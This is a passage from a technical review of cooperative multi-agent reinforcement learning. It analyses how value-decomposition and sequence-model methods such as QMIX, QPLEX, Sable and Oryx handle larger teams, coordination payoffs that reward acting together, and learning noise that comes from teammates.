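| COPA | 175.6 | 203.2 | 124.9 | 25% |
| COPA, $\beta = 3$ | 168.8 | 195.4 | 120.0 | 13% |
| COPA, $\beta = 8$ | 109.4 | 130.6 | 80.6 | 4% |

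Every method earns more with six agents than with five because more agents collect more resources. It is fairer to compare each method with a greedy rule that sends each agent to the resource it collects best. Attention QMIX earned 84% as much as the rule with five agents and 81% with six, while COPA fell from 152% to 143%. These small declines are weak evidence of how either method would perform with thirty agents, since the team grew by only one.

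The softmax is one possible cause of such losses. If one relevant entity has a score of 2 and four irrelevant ones have 0, the relevant entity gets a weight of 0.65. With 49 irrelevant entities and the same scores, its weight falls to 0.13. Training on small teams does not push a network to learn the larger gaps between relevant and irrelevant scores that large teams require.

COPA also helped in StarCraft battles where units started in scattered groups and could see only a short distance. With three to eight Zealots and Stalkers on each side, it won 26% of battles, compared with 13% for REFIL. But COPA had an advantage because it used messages during the battle. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, this violates decentralised execution.

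### Mixing over a graph or with a transformer

Other researchers changed only the mixer, so the agents still act without exchanging messages. *Graph Convolutional Value Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Naderializadeh, Hung and colleagues, 2020) introduces GraphMIX, which treats the agents as points in a graph with a weighted link between every pair. Each point starts with its agent's value. For each point, the mixer takes a weighted sum of these values and passes it through a small network that all points share. It then averages the results over the points and multiplies the average by a final set of weights.

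The edge weights come from attention over the agents' recurrent summaries, and softmax makes them positive. Taking absolute values keeps the other weights nonnegative, so the mixer is monotonic. Because the last stage is an average, the graph can have any number of nodes. But the hypernetworks still take in the global state, so they need a separate solution when the state gets longer.

GraphMIX won considerably more often than QMIX on 27m_vs_30m and on bane_vs_bane, the map with 24 Zerglings and Banelings. Hu and colleagues later got QMIX to win every battle on 27m_vs_30m by changing its training settings, so the graph may not be essential on that map. GraphMIX also performed only slightly worse when all links in the graph had equal weight, on the three maps where Naderializadeh and colleagues tried this.

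They also tested a move to larger teams, combining GraphMIX with RODE, a method in which agents choose roles before actions. They first trained six agents against 24 enemies. They then continued training with eight to twelve agents against 30 enemies, and win rates improved within a million steps. RODE alone could use its trained agents in a larger team but could not continue training them there, because its QMIX mixers had the wrong number of inputs.

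*Transformer-based Value Function Decomposition for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft* (Khan, Ahmed and Sukthankar, 2022) introduces TransMix, which replaces the mixer with a transformer with two to six attention layers. The transformer takes in the agents' values, their histories and the global state. It is designed to represent team values that a monotonic mixer cannot. Its weights are not restricted to be non-negative, so it does not guarantee IGM.

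On bane_vs_bane, TransMix won 100% of battles, QPLEX 98% and QMIX 89%. With ten Marines against eleven, the three methods' win rates were within three percentage points of each other. TransMix's layers have a hidden width of 2,048, compared with 32 in QMIX's mixer, so part of its advantage could come from size. Khan and colleagues trained and tested on the same maps, so they did not test transfer between team sizes.

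### Sequence models for up to a thousand agents

Much of the recent work on large teams gives up separate action and lets the agents choose one after another. The probability of a joint action becomes a product:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a_i \mid \mathbf{h}, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

Thirty robots with five actions each then make thirty choices among five actions, and each choice can take the earlier ones into account. This method uses no mixer and doesn't need the IGM condition. But collecting every agent's observations and passing along the earlier choices at each step requires a central computer or fast, reliable communication.

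The Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT) does this with attention, at quadratic cost. Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Sable*, replace attention with retention, which keeps a running total. As the model goes through the agents within a time step, it updates a matrix of fixed size and reads from it:

$$H_i = H_{i-1} + k_i^{\top} v_i, \qquad z_i = q_i H_i$$

Each agent adds one update to Sable's running total, so computation grows linearly with the number of agents. The total also carries over from one time step to the next and fades gradually, which gives Sable a memory of the episode. When Mahjoub and colleagues removed this memory, Sable scored about as well as MAT, so most of its advantage over MAT comes from the memory.

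Sable was tested with teams of 32, 64 and 128 agents on Level-Based Foraging and teams of 32, 512 and 1,024 on Neom, a new task in which the agents must together reproduce a repeating pattern. Its memory use grew at about the same rate as that of IPPO, whose agents learn independently. With 1,024 agents, MAT needed more than the graphics card's 80 gigabytes of memory. Sable kept learning steadily, and 40% to 50% of the agents ended up in the right position. IPPO did well at first, then got worse as training went on.

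This team is much larger than any in the value-decomposition tests above, but Neom requires little interaction between agents. Each agent observes whether its own position is correct, so the main difficulty is learning from a shared reward. To save memory at this scale, Sable processes the agents in blocks of 32, and agents in early blocks cannot use observations from later ones.

Mahjoub and colleagues compared Sable with QMIX only on SMAX, where the normalised scores were 0.94 for Sable, 0.93 for IPPO and 0.86 for QMIX. They did not test any value-decomposition method on Neom or with the large foraging teams. Multi-Agent Mamba, from *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (2024), also requires computation that grows linearly with team size, and it matched MAT's scores on standard benchmarks.

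In *Oryx*, Formanek, Mahjoub and colleagues (2025) adapted Sable to offline learning, in which the algorithm learns from recorded episodes without trying out actions itself. Oryx equalled or beat the best earlier results on more than 80% of 65 datasets. They also tested it with up to 50 agents on Connector, a game in which agents draw paths across a grid without blocking each other.

### From eight robots to thirty-two

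The largest increase in team size comes from Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Oryx and two offline versions of Sable on recorded episodes from small teams and tested them on larger teams with no further training. In the warehouse task, they trained on teams of 2 to 8 robots and tested on teams of 16 or 32. In Connector, they trained on teams of 3 to 13 agents and tested on teams of 18 to 45. A score of 1 means the model did as well as a Sable model trained directly on the test task.

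The best model averaged 0.62 in the warehouse and 0.85 in Connector. Crowding may explain part of the difference. In Connector, the board grew with the team. The largest training board had 8.5 agents per thousand squares and the largest test board had 8.7, so an agent's surroundings looked much the same. The small warehouse layout had at most four robots in training but up to 32 in testing. A single collision there ends the episode. On one crowded layout with 32 robots, the trained model sent robots that had finished their deliveries to a corner, out of the way.

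Variety in the training tasks mattered more than the amount of data. Compared with training on a single task, training on several multiplied the average test score by 5.4 in the warehouse and by 2.9 in Connector. Recording more episodes of the same warehouse tasks improved training scores, but test scores levelled off. Hidaoui and colleagues explain this with a bound on the reward lost on a new task:

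$$\text{loss} \le \varepsilon_{train} + 2L \cdot \min_i d(z_i, z_{test})$$

Here $\varepsilon_{train}$ is the largest loss on any training task, $d$ is the distance between two tasks in their rewards and transitions, and $L$ is how quickly a policy's total reward can change with that distance. More episodes can reduce only the first term, while additional tasks can reduce the second by putting a training task closer to the new one. The bound assumes that tasks change smoothly, which may not hold when a few more robots cause a jam in an aisle.

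All three models control the team centrally. The results therefore do not show that separately acting QMIX agents would transfer as well.

### What parameter sharing costs

Every model in this section shares parameters between agents, since a new teammate must be able to use the existing weights. Sharing keeps the network the same size as the team grows, but it also pushes the agents towards the same behaviour.

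Suppose $n$ identical robots have the same observations and exactly one of them should fetch a shelf. If they share a network and take its highest-valued action, either all of them go or none do. If each instead goes independently with probability $p$, the chance that exactly one goes is $np(1-p)^{n-1}$. This chance is highest when $p = 1/n$, but even then it is only 50% with two robots and 37% with thirty.

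The usual remedy is to add an identification number to each agent's input. The common format has one entry per agent, which ties the network to one team size again, and a network trained with eight identities has learned nothing about a ninth. Identity can also hinder transfer. Hidaoui and colleagues shuffled the order of the agents during training so that the model could not rely on that order. Without the shuffling and the masking of absent agents, test scores in the warehouse fell by about 16%.

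Describing what an agent can do avoids this problem. COPA's inputs include each agent's speed and skills, so the network can handle a new agent with a new combination of these, and the coach can send different strategies to agents that would otherwise behave alike.

Choosing in sequence also breaks ties, because the second robot knows that the first has already gone. Formanek and colleagues tested this with two agents in a maze who had to start by picking different colours. Oryx scored 0.94 out of 1 after learning from successful episodes. It scored 0 when the agents picked at the same time and everything else was unchanged. An offline method with a mixing network also scored 0. The comparison between the two versions of Oryx isolates the effect of simultaneous choice, but not the effect of shared weights.

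Sharing parameters may also work poorly for teams with different types of agents. GraphMIX's attention slightly lowered its win rate on MMM2, where ten units of different types fight together. Naderializadeh and colleagues suspect that the types need separate attention parameters. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021), Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues proposed a compromise in which only agents with similar abilities and goals share a network. The number of networks then depends on the number of agent types, so a warehouse with three types of robot needs three networks whether it has thirty robots or three hundred.

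## When the best action depends on what teammates do

Some jobs pay off only if several robots do them at the same moment. Suppose a heavy shelf takes two robots to lift. If both lift, the team earns 8. If only one lifts, the shelf tips over and the team loses 12. A robot can also wait or leave, and if neither robot lifts, nothing happens. The payoffs come from Son and colleagues:

| | Robot 2 lifts | Robot 2 waits | Robot 2 leaves |
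|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 lifts** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Robot 1 waits** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Robot 1 leaves** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Lifting instead of waiting gains robot 1 20 if robot 2 lifts, but loses it 12 if robot 2 waits. A monotonic mixer cannot represent this reversal. If lifting has the higher agent value for robot 1, the mixer must assign "lift, wait" a value at least as high as "wait, wait", although the true rewards are −12 and 0. If waiting has the higher agent value, the mixer must assign "wait, lift" a value at least as high as "lift, lift", although the true rewards are −12 and 8.

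The problem arises only because the robots choose at the same time. If robot 1 could see that robot 2 had already gripped the shelf, robot 1's agent value for lifting could depend on that observation.

### A poor fit is not always a wrong choice

*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) studies an idealised QMIX that finds the monotonic function with the smallest squared error over all joint actions. It presents the shelf table as a case where this function ranks the wrong joint action first. The paper's fit gives −12 to lifting together and is exact everywhere else, so its squared error is 20², or 400. But a function that gives 8 to lifting together and −6 to every other joint action is also monotonic, and its squared error is 8 × 6², or 288. For this table, the best monotonic fit ranks lifting together first.

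*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same table, except that the team earns 3 if both robots wait and 5 if both leave. The best monotonic fit now assigns lifting together a value of −8, with an average squared error of 36.2. The best monotonic fit that ranks lifting together first has an error of 45.6. Even with perfect training, a team using QMIX would therefore earn 5 instead of 8.

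### Why agents settle on the safe action

In practice, QMIX also fails on tables where a better monotonic fit exists. In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) raised the reward for lifting together from 8 to 12 and trained QMIX with mostly greedy exploration. QMIX learned a value of −12 for lifting together instead of 12.

The usual explanation is relative overgeneralisation, in which an agent judges an action by its average result over whatever its teammates happen to do, instead of by its result when they cooperate. Suppose robot 2 lifts with probability $q$. In the original table, robot 1 earns $20q - 12$ on average if it lifts and $-12q$ if it doesn't, so lifting is better only when $q$ is above 3/8. A robot that picks among three actions at random lifts a third of the time, which is slightly below that threshold, so both robots learn to avoid lifting.

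After that, the robots rarely lift together. If each robot takes a random action 5% of the time and otherwise plays safe, it lifts once in 60 steps on average, and both lift together once in 3,600. The stored experience then contains very few successes, so training barely penalizes a mixer that badly misestimates the value of lifting together.

Longer exploration can help. Tao and colleagues tested this on predator-prey, a standard task in which eight agents hunt eight prey on a grid. Two agents must choose "capture" on the same prey at the same time to earn a reward of 10, and a lone attempt brings a penalty. With a penalty of 2, QMIX failed when random exploration was phased out over 50,000 steps but succeeded when it was phased out over a million. QMIX failed on both schedules when the penalty was 5.

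A sum of agent values, as used in VDN, has the same weakness. In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) trained VDN and QMIX 30 times each on the Climbing game, where the best joint action gives a reward of 11 and a mismatch can bring a penalty of 30. VDN never got a reward above 6 per step. A few QMIX runs reached 11, but apparently by luck, because their value estimates for the other joint actions were far off.

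### When all N agents must commit

Now suppose $N$ robots must lift an object together. The team gets $R$ if all of them commit to the lift, and otherwise loses $p$ for each robot that committed. During exploration, each robot commits with probability 1/2, independently of the others.

With independent choices, the least-squares additive fit has a simple form. The gap between an agent's two values equals the gap between the team's average rewards when that agent commits and when it stays out:

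- If the agent stays out, the team cannot succeed. On average, $(N-1)/2$ teammates commit, so the average reward is $-p(N-1)/2$.
- If the agent commits, the team loses a further $p$. The exception is the one case in $2^{N-1}$ where every teammate commits, when the team gets $R$ and avoids a loss of $Np$.

The difference is

$$Q_i(\text{commit}) - Q_i(\text{stay out}) = \frac{R + Np}{2^{N-1}} - p$$

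so the fit favours committing only if

$$R > p\,(2^{N-1} - N)$$

More generally, if each teammate commits with probability $q$, the condition is $R > p\,(q^{-(N-1)} - N)$. The last column of the table shows how often teammates must already be committing to meet this condition when $R = Np$, so that the reward per robot for success equals the penalty for a failed attempt.

| Agents | Chance that all teammates commit at random | Reward needed under random exploration | Commitment rate needed if $R = Np$ |
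|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | above 0 | 25% |
| 5 | 1 in 16 | $11p$ | 56% |
| 10 | 1 in 512 | $502p$ | 72% |
| 20 | 1 in 524,288 | $524{,}268p$ | 82% |
| 30 | 1 in 537 million | 537 million $p$ | 87% |

Increasing the reward in proportion to team size does not help much, because the requirement doubles with each added robot. It is difficult to get nearly everyone to commit, but once they do, committing is the better choice for each robot, so a team that starts out coordinated can stay that way.

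QMIX's mixer can do better than a sum, but the reward $R$ required for it to favor committing also grows exponentially with the number of robots. A monotonic function that ranks staying out above committing can be exact everywhere except where all $N$ robots commit, with a squared error of at most $(R + (N-1)p)^2$. A monotonic function that ranks committing first has to give nearly the same value to all the other joint actions, because their true rewards fall by $p$ with each extra robot that commits. Its squared error is about $p^2 N 2^N / 4$. Ranking committing first can therefore give the better fit only if $R$ exceeds roughly $p\,(\sqrt{N 2^N}/2 - N)$, which is $41p$ for ten robots and about $90{,}000p$ for thirty.

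### When any three agents will do

The picture changes if any three robots can lift the shelf. The team gets $R$ if at least three commit, and otherwise loses $p$ for each one that did. The gap between an agent's two values in the additive fit is now

$$\frac{\binom{N-1}{2}(R + 2p) - Np}{2^{N-1}}$$

With four or more robots this is positive for any positive $R$, so the fit favours committing. But the gap shrinks quickly as the team grows, because a robot's choice decides between success and failure only if exactly two teammates commit. The probability of this is $\binom{N-1}{2}/2^{N-1}$, which is 7% for ten robots and less than one in a million for thirty. Almost all the variation in the reward then comes from teammates (see "How teammates' randomness hides each agent's contribution").

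This hardly matters if a robot loses nothing by committing to a successful lift, because when thirty robots act at random, at least three almost always commit. It matters if the other 27 could do something more useful. A larger team may find the solution faster if exploration is rare. When each robot normally stays out and commits 5% of the time, exactly two of a given robot's teammates commit in 25% of time steps on a team of thirty, compared with 6% on a team of ten.

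A team of thirty agents in which any three can complete the task can therefore be easier to train than a team of ten in which all ten must act together. Apart from team size, the difficulty of training depends on how many agents must act together and how many are to spare.

### Exploring together

The all-or-nothing case is hard partly because the robots explore independently. If they all committed whenever a shared coin toss came up heads, they would succeed half the time, and the additive fit would favour committing for any positive $R$ and any team size. Hu, Cui and colleagues name MAVEN and UneVEn as methods that coordinate exploration. MAVEN does this with random vectors that influence the agents' behaviour.

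Tao and colleagues use a weaker form of shared randomness, in which either every agent acts greedily or the whole team picks a random joint action. With six actions per agent and 5% exploration, two agents that normally avoid capturing then try it together once in 720 steps, compared with once in 14,400 if they explore independently. For ten agents, the chance that all of them pick a particular action together is one in 1.2 billion per step. For large teams, the shared randomness has to make agents choose the same action, which requires some idea of which joint actions are worth trying.

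### Weighted QMIX

Three well-known methods keep separate action but loosen the link between the agent values and the team value. Weighted QMIX keeps the monotonic mixer and changes what it tries to fit. Errors on promising joint actions count fully, while errors on the rest are multiplied by a small number $\alpha$. Rashid and colleagues propose two rules for choosing the promising ones:

- Central weighting gives full weight to the joint action that seems best and to any that might beat it.
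- Optimistic weighting gives full weight to every joint action that the mixer currently underestimates.

To recognise a promising joint action, the algorithm needs a better estimate of its value than the monotonic mixer can provide. Weighted QMIX therefore trains a second, unrestricted team value $\hat{Q}^*$, with its own agent networks and its own mixer. The monotonic part proposes the next joint action and $\hat{Q}^*$ evaluates it:

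$$y = r + \gamma\, \hat{Q}^*\big(s', \mathbf{h}', \arg\max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}', \mathbf{a}', s')\big)$$

The second team value adds cost only during training.

Both versions of Weighted QMIX solved eight-agent predator-prey with a penalty of 2, while QMIX did not. The second network, $\hat{Q}^*$, can also hurt performance. On the SMAC map corridor, Weighted QMIX did worse than QMIX until Rashid and colleagues changed that network's architecture.

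The weight $\alpha$ becomes a problem as $N$ grows. In the game where everyone must commit, with $R = Np$ and uniform sampling, the monotonic fit can favour committing only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.14 for ten agents and below one in two million for thirty. Tao and colleagues used 0.1 in all their tests. With a weight near zero, the algorithm learns almost nothing from most of its experience, and no weight helps if the successful joint action never appears in that experience.

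### QTRAN and QPLEX

QTRAN also trains an unrestricted team value. It adds up the agent values, as VDN does, but the sum (after a correction that depends on the situation) has to match the team value only at the joint action the agents currently prefer. For other joint actions, it may be higher than the team value but not lower. These conditions are enough to guarantee IGM, and in principle they cover every task that satisfies IGM, but QTRAN enforces them only through penalties in the training loss.

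QTRAN recovered the full payoff table in both of the two-agent games that Hu, Cui and colleagues tried, but performed poorly on SMAC. It also solved eight-agent predator-prey, though more slowly than Weighted QMIX. A later method uses QTRAN to combine the values of sub-teams (see "Mixing sub-team values instead of agent values").

QPLEX builds IGM into the formula for the team value:

$$Q_{tot} = \sum_i V_i \;-\; \sum_i w_i(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\,\big(V_i - Q_i(h_i, a_i)\big), \qquad w_i \ge 0$$

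Here $V_i$ is the highest of agent $i$'s values after history $h_i$. The second sum is a deduction, which is zero when every agent takes its own best action and zero or more otherwise. Because the weights $w_i$ depend on the whole joint action, the deduction can be 20 when one robot fails to lift and only 8 when both fail. QPLEX can therefore represent the shelf table exactly, but its mixer is larger and has to learn weights for exponentially many joint actions.

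A method that can represent a solution may not learn it. In tests by Hu, Cui and colleagues, QPLEX ranked the best joint action first in both games, but its value estimates for the others were far off, including −44 for a joint action worth 0. In tests by Rashid and colleagues, QPLEX failed on predator-prey.

QPLEX performed well with 24 and 27 StarCraft units, so it can train in large teams, but those battles depend little on agents committing to an action at the same time. Its failure on predator-prey with eight agents is more relevant to the problem in this section.

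### Valuing pairs and triples

Another option is to assign values to small groups of agents instead of individuals. In *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues tested this on games in which six agents each make a single decision. They trained small networks on 100,000 random joint actions and varied the group size from one agent (VDN) to three. Some versions used a few random groups, and others used every pair or triple.

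When the agents had to split evenly between two actions, networks that used every pair or every triple of agents ranked the joint actions almost perfectly. Randomly dividing the agents into separate pairs was not enough.

The six-agent version of the Climbing game was harder. The team gets 6 if all six agents choose the risky action, 0 if only some do, and 3 if none do. Only the method that used every pair of agents ranked the best joint action correctly. The method that used every triple gave that action a large negative value, although triples can represent everything that pairs can.

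This odd result suggests that the pairs succeeded by accident. Since the agents are interchangeable, the best-fitting sum over pairs depends only on how many agents choose the risky action, and it must follow a parabola, which here is high when nobody takes the risk, dips in the middle and rises again at six. The least-squares fit is 3.2 when all six take the risk and 2.1 when none do. Even if the team earned nothing when all six took the risk, the fit would still rank that joint action first, at 2.6 against 2.0. With triples, the curve can bend down again, and the fit at six is −0.7.

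In another game, the team earns 6 if exactly one agent sends a telegram and 0 otherwise. Every version overestimated the value of the joint action in which nobody sends one. The least-squares fit over pairs assigns 5.6 to that joint action and only 3.0 to joint actions with a single sender.

Larger groups also bring back some of the computation that value decomposition avoids. Thirty agents form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. Because the groups overlap, each agent can no longer find its part of the best joint action alone, and the team needs a search procedure that passes information between agents.

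### Removing the constraint

Hu, Cui and colleagues removed the monotonic constraint from QMIX. Without it, the agents' individual best actions need not form the best joint action, so the agents could learn accurate values and still choose badly. They argue that learning corrects this by itself if the agents mostly choose the actions they currently value most while exploring.

The analysis covers a game with one state and a mixer that reproduces every payoff exactly. The proof is meant to show that a solution is stable if the agents' preferred actions together form the best joint action. Otherwise the solution is unstable, meaning that a small disturbance pushes learning away from it. However, one step assumes that some agent can always raise the reward by switching alone to its part of the best joint action. This is false in the shelf example, where the team loses 12 if one robot starts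 lifting while the other waits, so the proof leaves out the case that makes coordination hard.

In experiments, the unconstrained version learned the correct payoffs in both two-agent games. On one hard SMAC map, however, just removing the constraint gave very poor results. One reason is that QMIX's learning target uses the highest team value at the next step, and without IGM the agents' separate choices no longer provide it.

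Hu, Cui and colleagues made two further changes. The target is averaged over several horizons and uses the joint action that the team actually took next, and the agents earn a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. With both changes, the method beat QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three SMAC maps with three to eight agents. On MMM2, their largest map, which has ten agents, it learned slightly more slowly than QMIX.

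### Escaping poor stable points

Tao and colleagues explain why methods that can represent the best joint action still fail to find it. The agents' current preferences affect what they learn next, for example by determining which joint actions they try often or which errors get full weight in training. A joint action is a stable point if agents that prefer it still prefer it after further training. Learning can stop at any stable point, including a bad one.

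In QPLEX, several poor joint actions can be stable. In ResQ, which adds a negative correction to a monotonic mixer, only the best joint action is stable, but the agents can drift away from it because other solutions fit equally well. In Weighted QMIX, sometimes no value of the weight $\alpha$ makes the best joint action stable.

This last finding conflicts with a guarantee by Rashid and colleagues that some $\alpha$ always works. A small example supports Tao and colleagues. Suppose agent 1's first action earns 4 or 0, depending on agent 2's action, and its second action earns 3.9 or 3 in the same cases. Ranking the second action first fits the payoffs better for every $\alpha$, so agent 1 chooses it and the team earns 3.9 instead of 4. The loss is tiny, but the guarantee does not hold for the actions the agents choose separately.

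The same paper proposes multi-round value factorization (MRVF), which lets agents revise their choices before acting. The first round works like QMIX. In each later round, the mixer learns only how much a joint action improves on the previous choice, with anything worse set to zero. In the modified shelf table, the first round leads both robots to leave, for a reward of 5. In the second round, lifting together is worth 8 − 5 = 3 and everything else is worth 0. A monotonic mixer can represent that table, so the robots switch to lifting.

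MRVF was the only method that did well on eight-agent predator-prey with a penalty of 5. Tao and colleagues also tested games in which the team loses points unless every agent picks a matching action. With five actions per agent, MRVF always found the best joint action for three agents and usually found it for five. With five agents and eight actions each, only 8 of the 32,768 joint actions had a positive reward. MRVF often missed the best one but still beat the other methods.

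To revise its choice before acting, each agent needs to know what all its teammates chose in the previous round, and a central network checks whether the new choice is better. This amounts to communication, so the agents no longer act separately. Three rounds also take several times as much computation as QMIX. MRVF still has to find a good joint action by chance before it can switch to it, which gets exponentially harder in an all-or-nothing task.

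### Redundancy in maintenance planning

Spare agents create a different kind of dependence, in which an action is useful only if nobody else takes it. Bhustali and colleagues studied this with a system of four deteriorating parts, each managed by an agent that can inspect it, repair it or do nothing. The system runs as long as at least $k$ parts work, so there are no spares when $k = 4$ and three when $k = 1$.

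The system is small enough to compute a near-optimal central plan. The table shows how much more each method cost than that plan, using the best of ten training runs.

| Parts that must work | QMIX | VDN | IPPO | Central learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0.0% | −0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 3 of 4 | 1.7% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| 2 of 4 | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.3% | 2.2% |
| 1 of 4 | 12.5% | 15.4% | 8.6% | 0.8% |

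The small negative figure is within sampling error. Averaged over all methods with separate agents, the extra cost rose from 0.3% with no spares to 10.3% with the most. Value decomposition went from among the best approaches without spares to among the worst with them. Agents that saw the condition of every part but chose their actions separately still lost 6.8% with the most spares, so better information did not solve the problem.

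Bhustali and colleagues explain the result using an example with two broken parts, only one of which needs to work. Suppose a breakdown costs 100 and the repairs cost 10 and 20, so the best plan is to make only the cheaper repair. With an additive fit, each agent's value for repairing exceeds its value for doing nothing by half the cost of a breakdown minus the cost of its repair. These differences are 40 and 30, so both agents repair. QMIX could in principle learn values that lead one agent to repair and the other to do nothing, but those values fit the payoffs with a squared error of 3,200, compared with 200 for values that lead both to repair.

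The mistake reverses in larger systems. If one working part out of $N$ is enough, and all are broken, a random repair by one agent prevents a breakdown only if no teammate makes a repair. The gap between its two values is then

$$\frac{c_f}{2^{N-1}} - c_i$$

where $c_f$ is the cost of a breakdown and $c_i$ the cost of the repair. With costs of 100 and 10, the gap becomes negative at five parts. Each agent then prefers to leave the work to others, and nobody does it. Once they all stop repairing, a single repair does make the difference, so the preference can swing back. Bhustali and colleagues tested at most four agents, since they could not compute the near-optimal plan for more, and leave the cost of separate action in larger systems as an open question.

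### Tests with more than ten agents

The largest team in these studies has 24 units, a mix of Zerglings and Banelings, on the SMAC map bane_vs_bane. Rashid and colleagues found that Weighted QMIX solved this map with both short and long exploration, while QMIX did not. MRVF also did better than QMIX there.

This is weak evidence about coordination, because independent Q-learning had already solved the same map easily. Tao and colleagues argue that SMAC as a whole is close to monotonic, partly because its reward comes mostly from damage to enemies. Concentrating fire on one enemy depends on teammates, but even this causes little trouble when one enemy is weaker than the rest. Attacking that enemy is both the best choice on average and the best joint plan, so a monotonic mixer finds it.

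The tests with strong dependence between simultaneous actions used much smaller teams. Predator-prey has eight agents, but a capture needs only two of them. The largest games in which every agent had to commit had six agents in Castellini and colleagues' study and five in Tao and colleagues' study. With six agents, the additive fit already needs a reward of $26p$ to favour committing, though this is far below the 537 million $p$ needed with thirty.

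## How teammates' randomness hides each agent's contribution

Large teams are hard to train even when no agent's best action depends on its teammates. Suppose each robot in a warehouse works in its own aisle, and the shared reward is the sum of their contributions. Each robot's contribution varies randomly from step to step, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of 1. Robot 1 can take either of two routes, and the better one raises its average contribution by 0.5.

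Robot 1 sees only the shared reward, so it has to compare the average reward on steps when it took one route with the average on steps when it took the other. The variances of $N$ independent contributions add up, so the shared reward has a variance of $N$. With $m$ steps split evenly between the routes, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $2\sqrt{N/m}$. If the true difference of 0.5 is to be twice the standard error, robot 1 needs

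$$m = 64N$$

steps. This is 320 steps with five robots and 3,200 with fifty. If robot 1 could see its own contribution, 64 steps would be enough for any team size.

The extra steps are needed because of cross-agent noise, the randomness in one agent's learning signal that comes from the other agents. All fifty robots can learn from the same 3,200 steps if they choose their routes independently, so the team does not need a separate 3,200 steps for each robot. Dividing the reward by $N$ does not reduce the number of steps needed, because it shrinks the effect and the noise by the same factor.

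### Why policy gradients get noisier

A policy-gradient method makes an agent's action more likely when the team's future reward was high. For one time step, the estimated update to agent $i$'s parameters is

$$\hat g_i = Q(s, \mathbf{a})\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction that makes action $a_i$ more likely, and $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the team's expected future reward after the joint action. If its teammates happen to act well, agent $i$ reinforces its own action whether or not that action helped.

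Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, worked out how much noise this adds. They compared $\hat g_i$ with an estimate that uses $Q_i(s, a_i)$, the average of $Q$ over everything the teammates might do. Both estimates are correct on average, but $\hat g_i$ varies more. The derivation has four steps:

1. In a given state, the extra variance equals the expected value of $\|\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i\|^2 \, (Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - Q_i(s,a_i))^2$.
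2. The squared gradient is at most $B_i^2$, where $B_i$ is the largest length the gradient can have.
3. What remains is the variance in $Q$ that comes from the teammates' choices. It is at most a sum with one term per teammate $j$, the variance of that teammate's local advantage. The local advantage is the difference between $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$ and its average over agent $j$'s own possible actions.
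4. If agent $j$'s local advantage never exceeds $\epsilon_j$ in size, its term is at most $\epsilon_j^2$. Adding up the discounted time steps contributes a factor of $1/(1-\gamma^2)$.

With $\epsilon$ for the largest of the $\epsilon_j$, the extra variance is at most

$$\frac{B_i^2}{1-\gamma^2} \sum_{j \ne i} \epsilon_j^2 \;\le\; (N-1)\,\frac{(\epsilon B_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

This is an upper limit, so the noise can grow more slowly than the team. When the team value is a sum of separate contributions, as in the warehouse example, the limit in step 3 holds exactly and the noise grows in proportion to the number of teammates. The formula also treats $\epsilon$ as fixed. If each agent matters less in a larger team, the noise grows more slowly, but the signal shrinks too.

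The proof assumes that the critics give exact values. In practice an independent learner has to estimate $Q_i$ from the same noisy shared rewards, so the result does not mean that methods such as IPPO avoid the problem.

The noise can also grow faster than the number of agents if the agents tend to do well or badly at the same time. In *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization*, Kapoor, Freed and colleagues (2024) add up the variance of each agent's part of the learning signal and the covariance of every pair. If each of $N$ parts has variance $v$, their upper limit works out at $N^2 v$, although they describe it as roughly linear in the number of agents. Only uncorrelated parts give $Nv$. A jam that delays every robot at once would bring the noise's growth closer to quadratic, although a critic that observes the jam can subtract its effect.

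### How much of this applies to QMIX

Kuba and colleagues explicitly exclude QMIX from their analysis because it learns values instead of action probabilities. In QMIX and VDN, cross-agent noise enters through the team's error $\delta$, which multiplies every agent's learning signal. In the warehouse example with fifty robots, this error has a standard deviation of about 7 even after VDN has learned accurate agent values, while the effect robot 1 has to learn is 0.5.

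Value decomposition does remove some of the noise, however. Let $u_j(a_j)$ be the average contribution of robot $j$ when it takes action $a_j$, and let $\xi_j$ be the part due to luck. For a task with a single step, VDN's error is

$$\delta = \sum_j \big(u_j(a_j) - Q_j(a_j)\big) + \sum_j \xi_j$$

The sum on the left shrinks as the agent values become accurate, because the team value takes every robot's action as an input and can account for teammates' choices. The sum on the right does not shrink. If all the variation came from route choices, 51 well-chosen joint actions would be enough to work out the effect of each of the fifty robots' route choices. If all the variation came from luck, VDN would need about as many steps as the simple comparison of averages.

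Early in training, both sums are large. In longer tasks, the error also includes uncertainty about the next state's value, which depends on what happens to every agent. So the same mechanism affects value decomposition, although the proof of proportional growth doesn't apply there.

Yang and Liu (2026) assert in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* that QMIX's learning signals still carry noise that grows with $N$, but they neither derive nor measure this. Their table of how each method's variance grows lists "N/A" for QMIX.

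### Measuring the noise with up to 1,500 agents

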